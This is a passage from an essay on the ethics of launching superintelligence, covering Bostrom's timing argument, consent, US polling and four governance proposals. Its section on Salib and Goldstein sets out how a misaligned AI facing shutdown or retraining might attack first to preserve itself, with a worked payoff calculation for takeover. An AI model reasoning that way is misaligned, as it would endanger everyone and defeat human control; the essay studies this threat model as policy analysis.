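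He also argues that people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, at least if life after superintelligence is no better than life now. The wait should also be longer if ordinary medicine becomes able to slow ageing. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to test, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and thinks the most useful pause may come then, before they release the system widely.

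Bostrom says that none of this supports a particular policy, and a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* stresses that other important factors are missing. The biggest omission is everyone not yet born. Someone who holds an equivalence view of extinction might not mind leaving them out, but Bostrom's own 2003 argument depends on counting them.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says these disclaimers aren't enough. He is angry that Bostrom published this part of the analysis first and left the rest for a future that may never come. He also doubts that most people would accept a large risk of dying soon for a chance of living to 1,000. In one version of Bostrom's analysis, extra years are worth less the more of them someone has, which leads to somewhat longer waits. But that version still measures what people would get from a longer life, and many people also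 care about their country, their religion or grandchildren who haven't been born yet.

Even existing people would disagree with one another about when to launch. If the risk fell by 10% of its current level each year, Bostrom's formula, applied to each person separately, implies that an 80-year-old with 9 years left would do best to launch when the risk reached 51%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should wait until it reached 13%. The risk would take about 13 years to fall from 51% to 13%, and the 80-year-old would probably be dead by then.

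### Who may say yes for everyone?

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent and the number of people at risk. A patient can refuse an operation, and if it goes wrong, he is usually the only one who dies. A company that launched a superintelligence would be risking everyone's life, including the lives of people who never agreed to it.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who sees a bridge starting to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström complains that the heads of AI companies have not asked the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, so the two gambles are not equally foolish, but the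 companies still need to ask.

Scott Aaronson called the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter". He put his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%.

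Scientists have decided for everyone before. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely and went ahead. A 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable". The physicists were right about the physics, but nobody outside the project had a chance to object.

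People who build AI are badly placed to consent on behalf of others, even if they are honest. They could gain money, influence and fame that most people would not share, while the danger would fall on everyone. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even higher risks. A founder who hopes to live for centuries may therefore take risks that would be unreasonable for humanity. He might do so even if he faced the same dangers as everyone else, and he would still be responsible for the result.

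Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. He also wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't require everyone's consent because, if each of 8 billion people had a veto, someone would certainly use it, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects in history.

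This is a reasonable minimum, but a majority can't consent to every risk on everyone's behalf. If 60% of the world voted to accept a 10% risk of extinction, 3.2 billion people would be exposed to it against their will, as would children too young to vote. A ban also imposes a choice on those who disagree, such as a dying man who might want to take the gamble. It will not be much comfort to him that the ban only leaves him with a disease he already had, whereas the launch creates a new danger for people who were healthy.

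Voters who permanently handed power to a superintelligence would give up their own freedom and that of everyone born later. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. A trial period would be easier to justify, if anyone could make sure that it ended.

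### What the public says

Nobody has held such a vote, but pollsters have asked some of the relevant questions. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute gave them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before asking what should happen.

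| View | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable | 64% |
| Expert-level AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable | 57% |
| Developers should build either as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Development should be slow and heavily regulated | 73% |
| There should be an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% |

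Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents say superhuman AI should never be allowed, while 34% would allow it once it is shown to be safe. The reasons against advanced AI that respondents supported most were human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an AI race, published the poll alongside a public call for a ban on superintelligence. The signatories, who included five Nobel laureates, wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His claim goes beyond the results. Only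 5% chose the fastest option, but about another 31% chose neither of the two answers that make up the 64%, and some of them may have had no opinion.

The questions also leave out the hardest choices. Few people will say that a dangerous product should go on sale before anyone has shown that it is safe. Someone who wants superhuman AI delayed might answer differently if the question mentioned a possible cure for her father's dementia. The published results don't show whether people would accept replacement by a wiser successor. Although they are good evidence that Americans have not consented to a race, they are weak evidence of what Americans would consent to.

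A less reliable poll shows how people can oppose AI development and still be resigned to it. Of 1,787 readers who answered an online question in Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46% wanted to stop AI development now and 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards were in place. Only 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Yet according to the headline, readers believe it is too late to stop. These readers chose to take part, so they don't represent the public.

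### Four proposals

Sutton hopes that people and AI systems with different goals can cooperate without a central authority deciding what any of them should want. Much of human life already works like this. A baker and a customer don't need to share a religion to agree on the price of bread. But if the customer robs the baker, the police can step in. Decentralised cooperation usually depends on someone being able to restrain its strongest member, and there might be nobody who could restrain a superintelligence.

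Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a worldwide halt. As Bostrom describes it, their plan would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. In practice, this means a very long delay, after which people genetically engineered to be extremely intelligent might help to build superintelligence safely.

The main objection to a halt is that it might be impossible to enforce, or might require too much force. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret military programmes or to the least cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous. Inspectors with enough power to prevent all this might become a tyranny, and a temporary ban might never end. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, which would help enforcement,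 but an algorithm is small enough to hide on a memory stick. The voluntary pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, which was too short to test any of these concerns.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from the possibility that people will build powerful AI systems with their own goals. The law now treats such systems as property, so an owner may switch one off or retrain it to pursue different goals. They argue that a misaligned system therefore has little to lose by attacking first. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. A system could then gain from years of peaceful trade and would lose those gains if it went to war. The argument doesn't depend on whether the systems can feel anything.

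Suppose the world's resources are worth 100 a year. In peacetime an AI system owns 60 and gains another 20 from trading with people, so peace is worth 80 to it. Attacking would give it a 75% chance of getting all 100 and a 25% chance of getting nothing, which is worth 75, so it keeps the peace. But if machines replaced most human workers and its gains from trade fell to 5, peace would be worth only 65 and it would attack. It would also attack if trade stayed at 20 but its chance of winning rose to 95%. A superintelligence would probably gain less from trade and be more likely to win. The proposal is therefore more promising for systems roughly as capable as people, and it might give people more time before anything stronger exists. It also creates a risk that a system allowed to own property could buy the farms legally.

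Sigal Samuel proposes a renewed humanism, which concerns what people value rather than what they may build. It could help persuade engineers who think that wanting humans to survive is a prejudice, and it would give voters a reason to object even to a kind successor. But most people don't seem to need persuading. If the American poll is roughly right, the public already wants AI companies to slow down but lacks a way to make them.
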